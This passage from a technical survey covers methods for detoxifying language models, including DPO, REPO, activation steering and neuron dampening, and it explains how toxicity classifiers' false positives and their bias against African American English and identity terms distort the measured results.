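SASA and DExperts barely worked here. At a temperature of 0.1, a gap of 2 between two logits becomes a gap of 20, so the most likely token gets almost all the probability and a moderate adjustment changes nothing. Saglam and Kalogerias give this explanation for SASA. Truncation is also a likely cause for DExperts, since it may leave only one or two candidate tokens. At a temperature of 1, with 25 continuations per prompt, SASA lowered GPT-2 Large's toxicity probability from 0.991 to 0.443. But it lowered the newer Qwen3-4B's only from 0.637 to 0.595,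 so temperature can't be the whole explanation.

TIDE's score of 0.003 is less impressive than it looks, because the method keeps trying until the text scores below 0.5 on Perspective, and the evaluation then uses Perspective with the same threshold. Saglam and Kalogerias therefore scored the texts again with Detoxify. On GPT-2 Large, TIDE's expected maximum toxicity was 25% lower than RAD's when measured with Perspective, at a similar perplexity, but only 6% lower with Detoxify (0.114 against 0.121). On Qwen3-4B, TIDE kept a large lead with Detoxify (0.091 against 0.237).

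TIDE is also slower than RAD, taking 4.4 seconds per prompt on GPT-2 Large, compared with 0.6, and 9.0 seconds on Llama 3.1 8B, compared with 1.0. On GPT-2 Large it generated and scored about 29 trial continuations per prompt. A simple filter could use the same scorer to pick the least toxic of 29 ordinary continuations, drawn at a higher temperature so that they differ. None of the six baselines did this, so it is unclear how much of TIDE's success comes from changing the embeddings and how much from trying many times.

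## Changing the model's weights and internal activity

Switching off a steering method brings the toxicity back because the model's weights haven't changed. Changing the weights could remove whatever produces the toxic text, but a lower toxicity score doesn't show whether it has been removed or only suppressed, meaning that it is still in the model but rarely active.

Researchers try to tell whether toxicity was removed or only suppressed by looking inside the detoxified model or altering it slightly. Suppression is more likely if a simple classifier can still detect toxicity from the model's internal activity, or if training on a few examples brings the abuse back. The fairest test would include a similar model that had never seen toxic text. If the detoxified model relearned abuse faster than that one, it must have kept some of what it had learned from toxic text.

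### Training with rewards and preferences

Reward-based training starts with people comparing pairs of answers. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict which answer they would prefer. The developer then adjusts the language model to raise this quantity:

average reward − β × KL(new model ‖ original model)

The KL divergence measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from the original ones. Without a penalty on this divergence, the model could drift towards strange texts that the reward model happens to score highly.

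Direct preference optimization (DPO), which dates from 2023, does without the reward model. Each training example is a prompt x with a preferred continuation y⁺ and a rejected one y⁻. In an invented pair for detoxification, the prompt is "The bridge opened in 1932 and". The preferred continuation is "carries two lanes of traffic", and the rejected one is "only a moron would drive over it". The loss for each pair is:

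loss = −log σ( β log [p(y⁺|x) / p₀(y⁺|x)] − β log [p(y⁻|x) / p₀(y⁻|x)] )

Here p is the model being trained, p₀ is a frozen copy of the original, and σ(u) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵘ). A larger β keeps the model closer to the original.

In the earlier referee example, "professional" had a probability of 24% and "idiot" had 9%. Before training, both ratios are 1 and the loss is 0.69. If training raises "professional" to 30% and lowers "idiot" to 3%, the ratios become 1.25 and 0.33, and with β = 1 the loss falls to 0.24. The loss depends only on the probabilities of texts, so any internal change that makes the insult relatively less likely will lower it, including one that only suppresses the insult.

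### What DPO changed in GPT-2

Lee, Bai and colleagues looked for the internal change in GPT-2 medium (*A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, 2024). They first had to find where the model represents toxicity.

Each of its 24 layers contains 4,096 neurons that work in the same way. A neuron has a key vector k, which determines when it becomes active, and a value vector v, which it adds to the model's internal activity x. Together they add:

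Σᵢ mᵢvᵢ, where mᵢ = f(kᵢ · x)

The function f turns the match between key and activity into a strength, mᵢ. The search had three steps:

1. Train a probe (a simple linear classifier) to recognise toxic comments from the model's last-layer activity. On Jigsaw's labelled comments it was 94% accurate. Its weights form a vector that points in the toxic direction.
2. Find the neurons whose value vectors point most nearly the same way. Lee and colleagues kept 128.
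3. Check which words each value vector makes more likely. One favoured swearwords, and another favoured words such as "delusional" and "arrogant".

These vectors influence the output. On the 1,199 hardest prompts in RealToxicityPrompts, the average Perspective score was 0.453. Subtracting the probe's vector from the last layer's activity lowered it to 0.245, and subtracting a single neuron's value vector lowered it to 0.305.

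For DPO, Lee and colleagues made 24,576 pairs of continuations to sentences from Wikipedia. They generated the harmless ones with GPT-2 without steering, and the toxic ones with PPLM, the gradient method described earlier, using the probe to steer towards toxicity instead of away from it. Training on about 6,000 pairs lowered the toxicity score to 0.208 and raised perplexity from 21.7 to 23.3.

The weights had hardly changed, and every set, including the toxic neurons, still had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its original. The toxic neurons were less active because many tiny changes in earlier layers had added up to a shift in the model's internal activity, which no longer matched those neurons' keys as closely. Lee and colleagues describe this as bypassing the toxic regions of the model. They suspect that the penalty for moving away from the original model leads to small changes spread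 over many weights.

They then made seven of the toxic neurons respond more strongly. The toxicity score rose to 0.458, about what it had been before DPO, and perplexity stayed at 23.3. DPO had therefore not removed the model's ability to produce toxic text. The experiment is weaker evidence about how DPO had worked, because it amplified the neurons well beyond their original strength. The same treatment might have made the original GPT-2 more toxic too.

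### A few neurons or nearly all of them

Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024) tested the explanation more directly in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*. In four original models, they set only the 256 most toxic neurons to their average post-DPO activity. If DPO worked mainly by quieting these neurons, this change alone should have removed most of the toxicity. The table gives average Detoxify scores on the same difficult prompts.

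| Model | Original | After DPO | Only toxic neurons changed | Share of DPO's effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.545 | 0.210 | 0.465 | 24% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.507 | 0.191 | 0.455 | 16% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.496 | 0.241 | 0.488 | 3% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.488 | 0.245 | 0.482 | 2% |

The rest of the effect came from small shifts across nearly all the neurons. After DPO, 52% to 58% of them pushed the model's activity less towards toxicity than before, and most of the others pushed it more. The earlier account had left out some of the helpful neurons, which pointed away from toxicity and had become more active. When Yang and colleagues copied only the helpful shifts into the original models, GPT-2 and Mistral became less toxic than DPO had made them (0.139 and 0.138), and Llama and Gemma came close to their DPO scores.

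Their method gives each neuron one average for all prompts, so it may miss effects that vary by prompt. Even so, a share of 2% or 3% is hard to reconcile with the idea that DPO mainly reduces the activity of a few toxic neurons. According to both papers, DPO suppresses toxicity, and Yang and colleagues describe the harmful abilities as thinly masked.

A single direction may also be too simple to represent toxicity. In GPT-2, Yang and colleagues separated three directions associated with different toxic words. The same neuron could push towards one and away from another.

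*Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* (2025) tested how well a newly trained probe could detect toxicity in a model's internal activity after DPO. The probe's AUC (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect) was 0.770 when a text classifier had supplied the toxicity judgements for training, 0.926 when one probe had supplied them, and 0.992 when ten probes had. The models trained with probes were slightly more toxic, at 0.14 to 0.15 compared with 0.11 for the model trained with the classifier. Ordinary DPO, which uses the classifier, therefore made toxicity harder to detect but did not hide it completely. DPO may have removed some of it, or the model may represent it in a form that a simple probe reads less well.

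### Attempts at removal

Mohammadi Sepahvand, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026), in *Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization*, designed a method called REPO to erase the internal difference between toxic and harmless text. It uses the same kind of pairs as DPO. A small network, the discriminator, reads the model's activity at each token and guesses whether the continuation is toxic. Training adjusts the language model to make the guesses fail, by minimising:

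α × L(retain) − (1 − α) × L(discriminator)

The first term measures how far the model's predictions on harmless text have moved from the original model's, and the second is the discriminator's error. Without the first term, the model could make the discriminator fail by treating all text alike.

To test whether detoxification had removed the toxicity, Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues trained the detoxified models again, on either ten toxic examples or 1,000 harmless ones. The table gives average Perspective scores for GPT-2 medium on RealToxicityPrompts, where the original model scored 0.513. NPO lowers the probability of rejected text, while RMU pushes the model's internal activity for unwanted text in a random direction.

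| Method | After detoxification | After 10 toxic examples | After 1,000 harmless examples | Reduction lost to the toxic examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REPO | 0.206 | 0.294 | 0.207 | 29% |
| DPO | 0.224 | 0.357 | 0.237 | 46% |
| NPO | 0.230 | 0.377 | 0.245 | 52% |
| RMU | 0.363 | 0.463 | 0.362 | 67% |

REPO held up best, but it still lost over a quarter of its effect after retraining on ten toxic examples. It is unclear how much of this loss was hidden toxicity coming back, because toxic examples can also teach a model new toxic behavior. In the same test, the toxicity score for another method, circuit breakers, rose from 0.332 to 0.678, well above the original model's score. The hidden toxicity can't exceed what the original model showed on the same prompts, so the retraining must have added some. Retraining the original GPT-2 on the same ten examples would have helped separate the two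 effects.

The other tests gave mixed results. When Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues cancelled the average shift in activity that detoxification had caused, REPO's toxicity score rose to 0.308 and DPO's to 0.315, so the two methods held up about equally well. Prompts optimised to bring the toxicity back raised DPO's score to 0.660 but REPO's only to 0.208. REPO is harder to undo than DPO in most of these tests, but it doesn't fully remove the toxicity.

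RMU's weak result fits other evidence that toxicity is harder to locate than a fact. *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (2026) also reports poor results from applying a method like RMU to toxicity. It attributes them to toxicity being spread across layers and proposes training several layers at once.

### Editing chosen weights

Direct editing changes selected weights, usually with much less training. Dong and colleagues combined DSCD with DINM, an editing method from *Detoxifying Large Language Models via Knowledge Editing* (2024). Like DSCD, DINM looks for the layer where safe and unsafe answers differ most, but it then adjusts that layer's weights to make the safe answer more likely. The paper acknowledges that this reduces the toxicity of the chosen region only to a certain extent, and that a whole layer is a coarse target. If toxicity is spread as widely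 as Yang and colleagues found, editing one layer is more likely to block it than to remove it.

ProFS, a 2024 method by Rheeya Uppaal and colleagues, removes directions instead of adjusting a layer. It compares the model's activity on toxic and harmless versions of a text, and extracts the few directions that account for most of the difference. If the columns of U are those directions, at right angles to each other and of length 1, the edit to a weight matrix W is:

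W′ = (I − UUᵀ)W

The edited weights can no longer produce output along those directions, so amplifying the associated neurons wouldn't restore it. Toxicity that the model represents in other directions or in unedited layers would remain.

### Steering the internal activity

Activation steering adds a vector to the model's internal activity, which suppresses toxicity without removing its source. Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, needed only two short prompts to make one, such as "Love" and "Hate". They recorded the activity h for each at a chosen layer and added the difference, multiplied by a strength c:

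h ← h + c(h₊ − h₋)

On 1,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, this method, ActAdd, lowered the average toxicity of OPT, a 2022 model from Meta, from 0.134 to 0.112, but raised perplexity from 8.9 to 13.8. For the newer Llama 3, toxicity fell only from 0.114 to 0.108. The paper describes the OPT result as 8% better than the best rival method, which scored 0.122, but the gap is only 0.010 and the rivals' figures come from earlier papers. Switching from OPT to an unsteered Llama 3 reduced toxicity almost as much as steering OPT did, and gave more fluent text.

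Suau, Delobelle and colleagues (2024), in *Whispering Experts*, turned down individual neurons instead. Their method, AurA, tests how well each neuron's activity separates 500 toxic sentences from 2,000 harmless ones. It multiplies the neuron's output by:

α = 1 − 2(AUROC − 0.5)

A neuron's AUROC is the chance that it responds more strongly to a random toxic sentence than to a random harmless one. A neuron with an AUROC of 0.75 loses half its output, and one at 0.5 or below keeps all of it. A developer can build these reductions into the weights, which makes the change permanent without training.

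AurA lowered Mistral-7B's toxicity probability from 0.380 to 0.173 and raised its perplexity from 6.24 to 6.96. It lowered GPT-2 XL's toxicity probability less, from 0.382 to 0.289, while DExperts lowered it to 0.321. On average, human raters found text generated with AurA about half as toxic as the original models' text. The choice of neurons matters, because turning down random neurons in a control test damaged the model's predictions and hardly changed its toxicity.

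Suau and colleagues also tried silencing the most toxic neurons completely. This worked better than AurA on Mistral and Llama 2, but it lowered Llama 2's score on common-sense questions by about four points. Silencing too many neurons made the models break down.

### How large the gaps are

Nguyen, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller*, tested several steering methods together and reported how much the results varied. Their own method, PID-AcT, borrows from the controllers that hold a machine at a set temperature or speed. At each layer k, it takes the difference r(k) between the average activity for harmless and toxic text, then adds:

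u(k) = K₁r(k) + K₂ Σⱼ r(j) + K₃[r(k) − r(k−1)]

The sum runs over the earlier layers. The first term corrects the current difference, the second corrects the difference that has built up over those layers, and the third limits overshooting. Mean-AcT, the closest rival, uses only the first term. Both methods calculate each layer's vector after steering the layers before it. CAA averages the difference over many examples, and ITI steers selected parts of the model.

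The table gives the percentage of continuations that a toxicity classifier flagged, for 1,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts. Each figure is the average of ten runs, with the reported spread.

| Method | Gemma2-2B | Points below unsteered | Llama3-8B | Points below unsteered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 4.17 ± 0.32 | – | 5.80 | – |
| ActAdd | 3.96 ± 0.24 | 0.21 | 5.57 ± 0.45 | 0.23 |
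| AurA | 2.12 ± 0.27 | 2.05 | 1.90 ± 0.61 | 3.90 |
| CAA | 1.20 ± 0.25 | 2.97 | 1.82 ± 0.36 | 3.98 |
| ITI | 0.74 ± 0.18 | 3.43 | 1.60 ± 0.22 | 4.20 |
| Mean-AcT | 0.68 ± 0.21 | 3.49 | 1.21 ± 0.41 | 4.59 |
| PID-AcT | 0.51 ± 0.21 | 3.66 | 0.72 ± 0.49 | 5.08 |

Most of these methods clearly work, but the best ones are hard to tell apart. Nguyen and colleagues report that PID-AcT lowers Gemma's toxicity by a factor of 8.2. By the same calculation, Mean-AcT lowers it by a factor of 6.1. The resulting toxicity rates differ by 0.17 percentage points, or about two texts in a thousand.

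If the spread is the standard deviation over ten independent runs, that gap is 1.8 standard errors, so it could easily be chance. On Llama the gap is 0.49 points, or 2.4 standard errors. A large AI model acting as a judge scored Gemma 3.70 ± 0.14 with Mean-AcT and 3.40 ± 0.04 with PID-AcT, so a small improvement is probably real. PID-AcT also lowered Gemma's score on the MMLU exam from 53.1% to 51.3%, while Mean-AcT lowered it to 51.8%.

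Relative figures can make such gaps look large. *Concept Heterogeneity-aware Representation Steering* (2026) reports reductions of up to 43% compared with Linear-AcT, a close relative of Mean-AcT. In the test by Nguyen and colleagues, Linear-AcT left Llama3-8B at 1.68%. A 43% reduction from that level would be about 0.7 percentage points.

A method can also look better only because it steers more strongly, so *GAPS* (2026) compares methods at matched toxicity levels. Its method steers only where the context requires it. At equal toxicity, it preserved more of Gemma-3 4B's MMLU score than constant steering did, but made little difference for Qwen-3 1.7B.

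### CausalDetox and its 5.34%

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *CausalDetox*, steer attention heads, the parts of a model that carry information between tokens. ITI chooses the heads whose activity best predicts toxicity. But a head can predict toxicity without causing it, so CausalDetox ranks heads by their probability of necessity and sufficiency:

PNS = P(toxic with the feature present, and not toxic with it absent)

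Nobody can observe the same text with a feature both present and absent, so CausalDetox estimates a lower bound from recorded activity. It uses a statistical model to account for influences the heads share, such as the topic. The ranking is causal only to the extent that the model's assumptions hold.

The paper's abstract reports "up to 5.34% greater toxicity reduction" than the baselines. This figure matches the result for Qwen-7B on ParaDetox, a set of toxic sentences with polite rewrites. The average Detoxify score was 0.4559 ± 0.0460 without steering, 0.4345 ± 0.0258 with ITI and 0.3811 ± 0.0233 with CausalDetox. CausalDetox's score is 5.34 percentage points lower than ITI's, a relative reduction of 12%.

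That result depends on the settings. It came from steering 36 of Qwen's heads. At the same strength, CausalDetox scored 0.4158 with 18 heads and 0.4113 with 72, both much closer to ITI's score. The stronger evidence for CausalDetox is that it scored lower than ITI in all 12 combinations of model and dataset, though some of the gaps were only about 0.01.

Wang and colleagues also had two people rate 60 outputs from Llama 3 8B without knowing which method had produced them. The share they judged toxic was 0.240 without steering, 0.203 with ITI and 0.184 with CausalDetox. If each method had 60 outputs, CausalDetox had about one fewer toxic output than ITI and three or four fewer than the unsteered model. The paper reports the latter difference as a 23.3% improvement.

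### A model that writes its own training pairs

DPO needs pairs of toxic and harmless text, which usually come from people or from another model. Zhang, Jiang and Zou (2026), in *Cleansing the Artificial Mind*, had the model make them itself. Their method, Self-Reflective Detoxification (SRD), works as follows:

1. The model writes freely, then marks the expressions in its own text that it considers toxic. The most frequent ones become a list of warning signs.
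2. The model continues a set of prompts. Whenever it writes an expression on the list, it checks whether the whole sentence is toxic.
3. If so, it rewrites the sentence and continues from the new version. The original and the rewrite become a training pair.
4. DPO trains the model on these pairs.

SRD requires a model that can recognise toxicity. When asked to classify sentences from ToxiGen, the base version of Llama 3.1 8B wrongly flagged 53% of the harmless ones as toxic. The instruction-tuned version flagged 1%, so SRD uses instruction-tuned models.

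The table gives the percentage of continuations that Perspective scored as toxic on ToxiGen prompts. For comparison, it includes DPO trained on pairs written by people (ParaDetox) and by ChatGPT (DetoxLLM).

| Model | Before | ParaDetox pairs | DetoxLLM pairs | SRD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 39.5 | 27.8 | 25.3 | 20.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | 38.3 | 30.1 | 28.0 | 21.5 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 33.7 | 16.3 | 17.2 | 8.0 |
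| Qwen2.5-7B | 37.1 | 33.6 | 30.7 | 13.7 |

These gaps are large, and SRD, unlike some methods described earlier, made its pairs without using the scorer. But its training prompts came from the same dataset as the test prompts, while those for the other two sets of pairs did not. In a fairer comparison on Llama 3.2 3B, SRD and a rival method, CMD, used the same 6,000 prompts. Toxicity fell from 26.8% to 11.4% with SRD and to 14.4% with CMD, so the choice of prompts probably explains part of SRD's larger lead in the earlier comparison.

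SRD had less effect on the worst cases. The highest score for any output from Llama 3.1 8B fell only from 96.8% to 90.6%. The perplexity of its text rose from 1.85 to 4.44, although the paper says quality did not suffer significantly.

### What assistant training does to the baseline

Most assistants become less toxic without a dedicated method. The answers used in instruction tuning are mostly polite, and people comparing two answers usually prefer the civil one, so training meant to make a model helpful also makes abuse less likely. An assistant also answers a message instead of continuing it in the same tone. For Llama 3.1 8B, as noted earlier, instruction tuning cut the toxicity figure on harmless prompts from about 20% to 2.6%.

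A later detoxification method therefore has less toxicity to remove. One that halves toxicity lowers it by about 10 percentage points on the base model and 1.3 on the assistant, so the same relative effect produces a drop about an eighth as large. Difficult prompts leave more toxicity to remove, as in the SRD tests, where it started at 34% to 40%.

The low baseline can also disappear, which suggests that assistant training suppresses toxicity too. In tests by Kini and colleagues, toxicity more than doubled after further training on worked-out reasoning, which wasn't meant to teach abuse. A developer who adapts an assistant for a new purpose needs to remeasure its toxicity before using the original model's score as the baseline.

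## Classifier errors when toxic text is rare, and who bears them

When a model writes little toxic text, a classifier's mistakes on harmless text can outnumber its correct detections. Toxicity classifiers are more likely to flag harmless text if it mentions gay people or is in African American English, and detoxifying a model with such a classifier can make it worse at that kind of text.

### How false positives take over

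Let π be the share of a model's texts that really are toxic, s the share of toxic texts that the classifier catches, and f the false-positive rate, which is the share of harmless texts that it flags. Then:

flagged share = sπ + f(1 − π)

share of flags that are right = sπ / [sπ + f(1 − π)]

Suppose a classifier catches 80% of toxic texts and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. The table shows how it classifies 100,000 texts from a model before and after detoxification.

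| | Before (π = 3%) | After (π = 0.2%) |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic texts | 3,000 | 200 |
| Toxic texts flagged | 2,400 | 160 |
| Harmless texts flagged | 970 | 998 |
| Share of flags that are right | 71% | 14% |
| Flagged share | 3.4% | 1.2% |

The model has become 15 times less toxic, but the share of its text that is flagged has fallen only by a factor of about three. Most of the text still flagged is not toxic, and no further detoxification could bring the flagged share below about 1%. These errors have a larger effect on toxicity probability, the chance that at least one of a prompt's continuations is flagged. With 25 continuations per prompt, a model that never wrote anything toxic would still score 1 − 0.99²⁵, or 22%.

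A better classifier also shrinks the gap between two models. With s = 0.7 and f = 0.005, true toxic rates of 1% and 0.5% give flagged shares of about 1.2% and 0.85%, so a method that halved toxicity seems to have cut it by 29%. In general:

measured difference = (s − f) × true difference

Researchers who know s and f can recover the true rate by computing (flagged share − f) / (s − f), but when toxicity is rare, a small error in f causes a large relative error in the result. In the table's second case, a researcher who believed that f was 1.2% instead of 1% would get a negative toxic rate.

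Language models used as moderators can have much higher error rates. *Safety-Flag* (2026) reports that Llama-3.1-8B raised false alarms on 85% of harmless content and missed 8% of harmful content, while OLMo-2-7B raised false alarms on 10% and missed 54%. At those rates, if two models truly differed by ten percentage points in how often they produced harmful text, the measured difference would be 0.7 points with Llama and 3.6 with OLMo. The benchmark includes harmless items that look suspicious, so false alarms should be rarer on ordinary text.

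False flags can be common even when toxic text is rare. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026), people flagged 2.4% of a random set of posts. Gemma 3 flagged 28.1% with one kind of example in its instructions and 55.1% with another. Even if it caught every post people flagged, at most 9% of its flags would have been right in the first case and 4% in the second. The choice of model matters a great deal, since Gemini 3.5 flagged less than 6% of posts throughout.

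### When the errors differ between models

The formula for the measured difference assumes that the classifier has the same error rates on both models' texts. If the rates differ, the classifier can produce a difference where none exists or reverse a real one. Yue and Vance (2026), in *"You" Is Not Toxic*, give an example from 1.25 million news comments labelled by crowd workers. Claude Haiku 5.5 flagged 12% of the harmless comments that contained no "you" and 51% of those with at least four second-person words. A single human rater flagged 6% and 10%, respectively.

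Replies deeper in a conversation address someone more often, so toxicity measured with Haiku's labels rose by 0.93 percentage points with each level of reply, while toxicity measured with the crowd's labels fell by 0.12 points. The textbook correction for error rates raised the false increase to 2.02 points per level because it assumes that error rates are the same for all text.

A detoxified model that addresses its reader more often than its baseline does could in principle get a worse score for the same reason. But Yue and Vance did not find this bias in conversations between people and chatbots, so researchers need to test for it on their own texts. DeepMind found in 2021 that detoxification can change error rates in other ways too.

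### DeepMind's 2021 experiment

Welbl and colleagues applied three kinds of detoxification, alone and combined, to their 1.4-billion-weight model:

- **Data filters.** They removed every training document with a Perspective score above 0.2, 0.1 or 0.05 and trained a new model on the rest. This kept 85%, 57% and 22% of the documents.
- **An output filter.** The model wrote up to four continuations and stopped at the first one that a separate classifier scored below 0.01. If none did, the filter returned the one with the lowest score.
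- **PPLM**, the gradient-based steering method.

The output filter uses a classifier trained on news comments, so that Perspective does not both select the continuations and score them. The toxicity probabilities in the table come from Perspective.

| Detoxification | No prompt | Toxic prompts | Harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.16 | 0.87 | 0.44 |
| Data filter at 0.2 | 0.09 | 0.63 | 0.28 |
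| Data filter at 0.1 | 0.11 | 0.56 | 0.20 |
| Data filter at 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.41 | 0.17 |
| Output filter | 0.01 | 0.31 | 0.05 |
| PPLM | 0.05 | 0.76 | 0.25 |
| Data filter at 0.05 and output filter | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.01 |
| All three | 0.00 | 0.08 | 0.01 |

The output filter reduced toxicity more than any data filter, although it needed no retraining. Toxicity scores came close to zero only when the model had no prompt or a harmless one. Even the strongest combination produced something toxic for 8% of toxic prompts.

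If all harmless prompts were equally likely to produce a flagged continuation, a toxicity probability of 0.01 would mean that Perspective flagged about one continuation in 2,500. Its false-positive rate on this text must then have been far below the 1% in the invented example. But truly toxic continuations had also become very rare, so false positives could still outnumber them.

### What human raters found

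To check the scores, Welbl and colleagues had people rate 300 continuations for each setting. A random sample would have contained very few high-scoring texts, so the researchers included more of them and weighted the averages to correct for this. The raters saw the longer texts described earlier.

Human ratings of toxicity mostly fell along with Perspective's scores, so the methods did reduce toxicity as people see it. But raters found far fewer toxic texts among those scoring above 0.75 than the scores suggested, and after strong detoxification most of these high-scoring texts were false positives. According to DeepMind's summary, their average human rating dropped to nearly zero while their average Perspective score stayed at about 0.85. A description of a refreshing beer scored 0.90, and an advertisement for double bass lessons scored 0.95.

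There is the least evidence for the strongest detoxification, which combined all three methods, because only three of the rated texts were in the highest score band. But the pattern also appears with the strictest data filter alone. For high-scoring continuations of toxic prompts, the rank correlation between human ratings and Perspective's scores was 0.65 for the original model and 0.13 for the filtered one.

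Many of the false positives mentioned identity groups. The word "gay" appeared in 0.7% of all the original model's texts and in 4.1% of those that scored above 0.5. For the model with the strictest data filter, the word appeared in 30.2% of the texts that scored above 0.5. The share containing "Muslim" rose from 3.9% to 11.7%.

The figure of 30.2% doesn't necessarily mean that the filtered model wrote more flagged texts about gay people. Filtering removed most of the other flagged texts, so the ones with "gay" would have become a larger share even if their number had stayed the same. The toxicity probabilities for the longer texts allow a rough estimate. If prompts within each group were equally risky, the filter cut flagged texts to about an eighth, which alone would raise 4.1% to about a third. (With 20-token texts, the same calculation gives only 14%.)

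One of the researchers read 50 of these texts and judged 32% to be false positives, 34% toxic and 34% unclear. This was a quick check by one person, but it suggests that the group included both toxic texts and classifier errors. A developer who kept lowering the score would reduce both, and might do so by making the model avoid the subject.

### The cost to the model

Welbl and colleagues found that data filtering made the model worse at predicting text, as measured by the loss per token (the logarithm of perplexity). The strictest filter raised the loss on the least toxic web documents by 0.17, an increase of about 19% in perplexity. On documents that Perspective scored as toxic, the loss rose by 0.90, which made perplexity about two and a half times as high. Part of this second increase is intended, since a detoxified model should assign low probability to abuse. But some of the documents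 scored as toxic were harmless ones that Perspective misclassified.

The filtered model's overall loss was about the same as that of an unfiltered model with 417 million weights, less than a third of the size. Its accuracy on LAMBADA, a test of using context from a long passage, fell from 50.1% to 34.9%. Some of this may have come from training on only 22% of the documents, although the researchers saw no sign of overfitting. Human raters noticed little difference in the text, and their ratings for grammar, clarity and consistency with the prompt stayed within four percentage points of the original model's.

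Filtering also made the model less useful for detecting toxicity. A classifier trained on the filtered model's internal activity had an F1 score of 0.73, compared with 0.78 for the original. This supports the argument that a model needs to be trained on some toxic text to represent toxicity well.

### Text about and by marginalised groups

The loss rose more on harmless text about some groups of people than about others. Welbl and colleagues compared the models on Wikipedia sentences. The original model predicted sentences about female and male actors almost equally well, with losses of 3.414 and 3.412, but after data filtering the loss was higher for female actors. Of the four ethnic groups, Hispanic Americans had the lowest loss under the original model, at 3.46 compared with 3.68 for European Americans, but filtering raised their loss the most.

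The pattern was the same for dialect. The original model already had a higher loss on tweets in African American English (5.53) than on tweets in what researchers call White-Aligned English (4.77), probably because so few C4 documents are in African American English. Filtering widened the gap. Perspective gave 27.9% of the African American English tweets a score above 0.5, compared with 15.4% of the others. These were two separate samples, so some of that difference could reflect a real difference in toxicity.

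The tweets also served as prompts. Before filtering, the toxicity probability was 0.72 after tweets in African American English and 0.59 after the others. Filtering lowered these to 0.22 and 0.14. Human raters found similar toxicity for both dialects, which Welbl and colleagues took as a sign that the automatic scores were misleading. Their test was too small to establish this. If prompts are equally risky, toxicity probabilities of 0.72 and 0.59 mean that about 5.0% and 3.5% of single continuations are toxic. This 1.5-point gap is smaller than the standard errors of the human averages, which were two to four points with 100 texts per group.

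A small rise in loss doesn't prove that a method is fair. Suppose an output filter rejects nearly every text about women but lets each one through with a probability of at least ε. A text of n tokens then keeps at least ε times its original probability, so:

rise in loss per token ≤ −ln(ε) / n

If ε is one in 100 million and the text has 100 tokens, the loss rises by at most 0.18, even though the model would almost never write about women. A small difference in loss is therefore only weak evidence that a group was not harmed, though a large difference is good evidence that it was.

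### A second test with four methods

Earlier in 2021, a different team from the one behind *Leashing the Inner Demons* had found similar effects with GPT-2 medium (Xu, Pathak and colleagues, *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*). They tested PPLM, GeDi, further training on clean comments, and an output filter that chose the least toxic of ten texts.

"Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices" measured perplexity on harmless tweets in African American English, on versions of the same tweets in White-Aligned English, and on 1,000 harmless tweets containing words such as "gay" or "Muslim". Detoxifying with PPLM raised perplexity 2.1-fold on the White-Aligned tweets and 4.3-fold on the tweets with identity terms. Both increases are relative to the model's perplexity on the same tweets before detoxification, so the difference can't come from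 one set having been harder from the start.

The largest gap came from GeDi. Without detoxification, perplexity was about three times as high for African American English as for White-Aligned English. As GeDi's strength increased, the ratio rose to almost 400. This comparison is cleaner than DeepMind's because the paired tweets express the same content in two dialects.

Perplexity rises steeply when a method makes a few ordinary words almost impossible, so a ratio of 400 doesn't mean the model's writing became hundreds of times worse. GeDi's default strength gave nearly infinite perplexities, so Xu and colleagues used a much weaker setting for their main comparison.

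In a more practical test, crowd workers compared continuations from GPT-2 and the detoxified versions for 50 prompts in each dialect. All the methods reduced toxicity, but the detoxified text was consistently worse after African American English prompts. The biggest loss was in staying on topic, where workers preferred GeDi's text half as often as after White-Aligned prompts. The output filter doesn't change the model's perplexity, so only the crowd workers' comparison could detect its side effects.

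### Is the trade-off avoidable?

Xu and colleagues attribute the damage to spurious correlations in the labelled comments, and all four methods learn from such comments. Dialect is correlated with the toxic label because raters unfamiliar with African American English sometimes mistake it for abuse. Identity terms are correlated with the label, even when every comment is labelled correctly, because a lot of real abuse is aimed at minorities.

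The problem occurs in more than one dataset. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026), a review, cites a 2019 study that trained classifiers on five sets of labelled tweets. All five classifiers predicted abuse substantially more often for tweets in African American English than for those in Standard American English.

If biased labels cause the trade-off, better labels should reduce it. Welbl and colleagues write that the trade-off is "not necessarily unavoidable", particularly with less biased classifiers. One early attempt, *Unified Detoxifying and Debiasing in Language Generation via Inference-time Adaptive Optimization* (2022), reports reducing toxicity and social bias together with little loss of quality. But it covers only gender and race bias, so it doesn't show whether the trade-off can be avoided for dialect.

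Better labels would fix the raters' mistakes, but they can't change whom abusers target. Even a perfect filter would remove more documents that mention a frequently insulted group, leaving the model with less text about that group. Developers would also have to add harmless text by and about the group, as Jigsaw did for Perspective.

Veloso, Hirlimann and colleagues (2025) give some evidence in *SLAyiNG* that this can work. They collected 3,405 harmless examples of queer slang from subtitles, Reddit and podcasts, and trained OLMo-1B further on them. As expected, the model became better at predicting such slang. Its score on a separate test of anti-queer bias also improved for every community covered.

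A developer may never notice the problem if the same classifier filters the data and scores the finished model, and Hartmann and colleagues point out that Perspective often did both. A model that avoids African American English because of Perspective's filtering then gets a good score from Perspective. They add that outsiders can measure Perspective's bias but can't trace its cause, because Jigsaw did not document who the raters were.

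### Do newer classifiers still make these errors?

Tests from 2025 and 2026 show that the bias persists in several tools, although its size varies a lot. In the queer slang collection, the classifier used to filter Dolma, a large training corpus, flagged 7.8% of the harmless examples as toxic, while another classifier, HateBERT, flagged 31.2%. Both also gave high scores to expressions without slurs, such as "throw shade". *How AI Fails* (2025) found that a toxicity model had a higher false-positive rate for African American English than for standard English at nearly every threshold.

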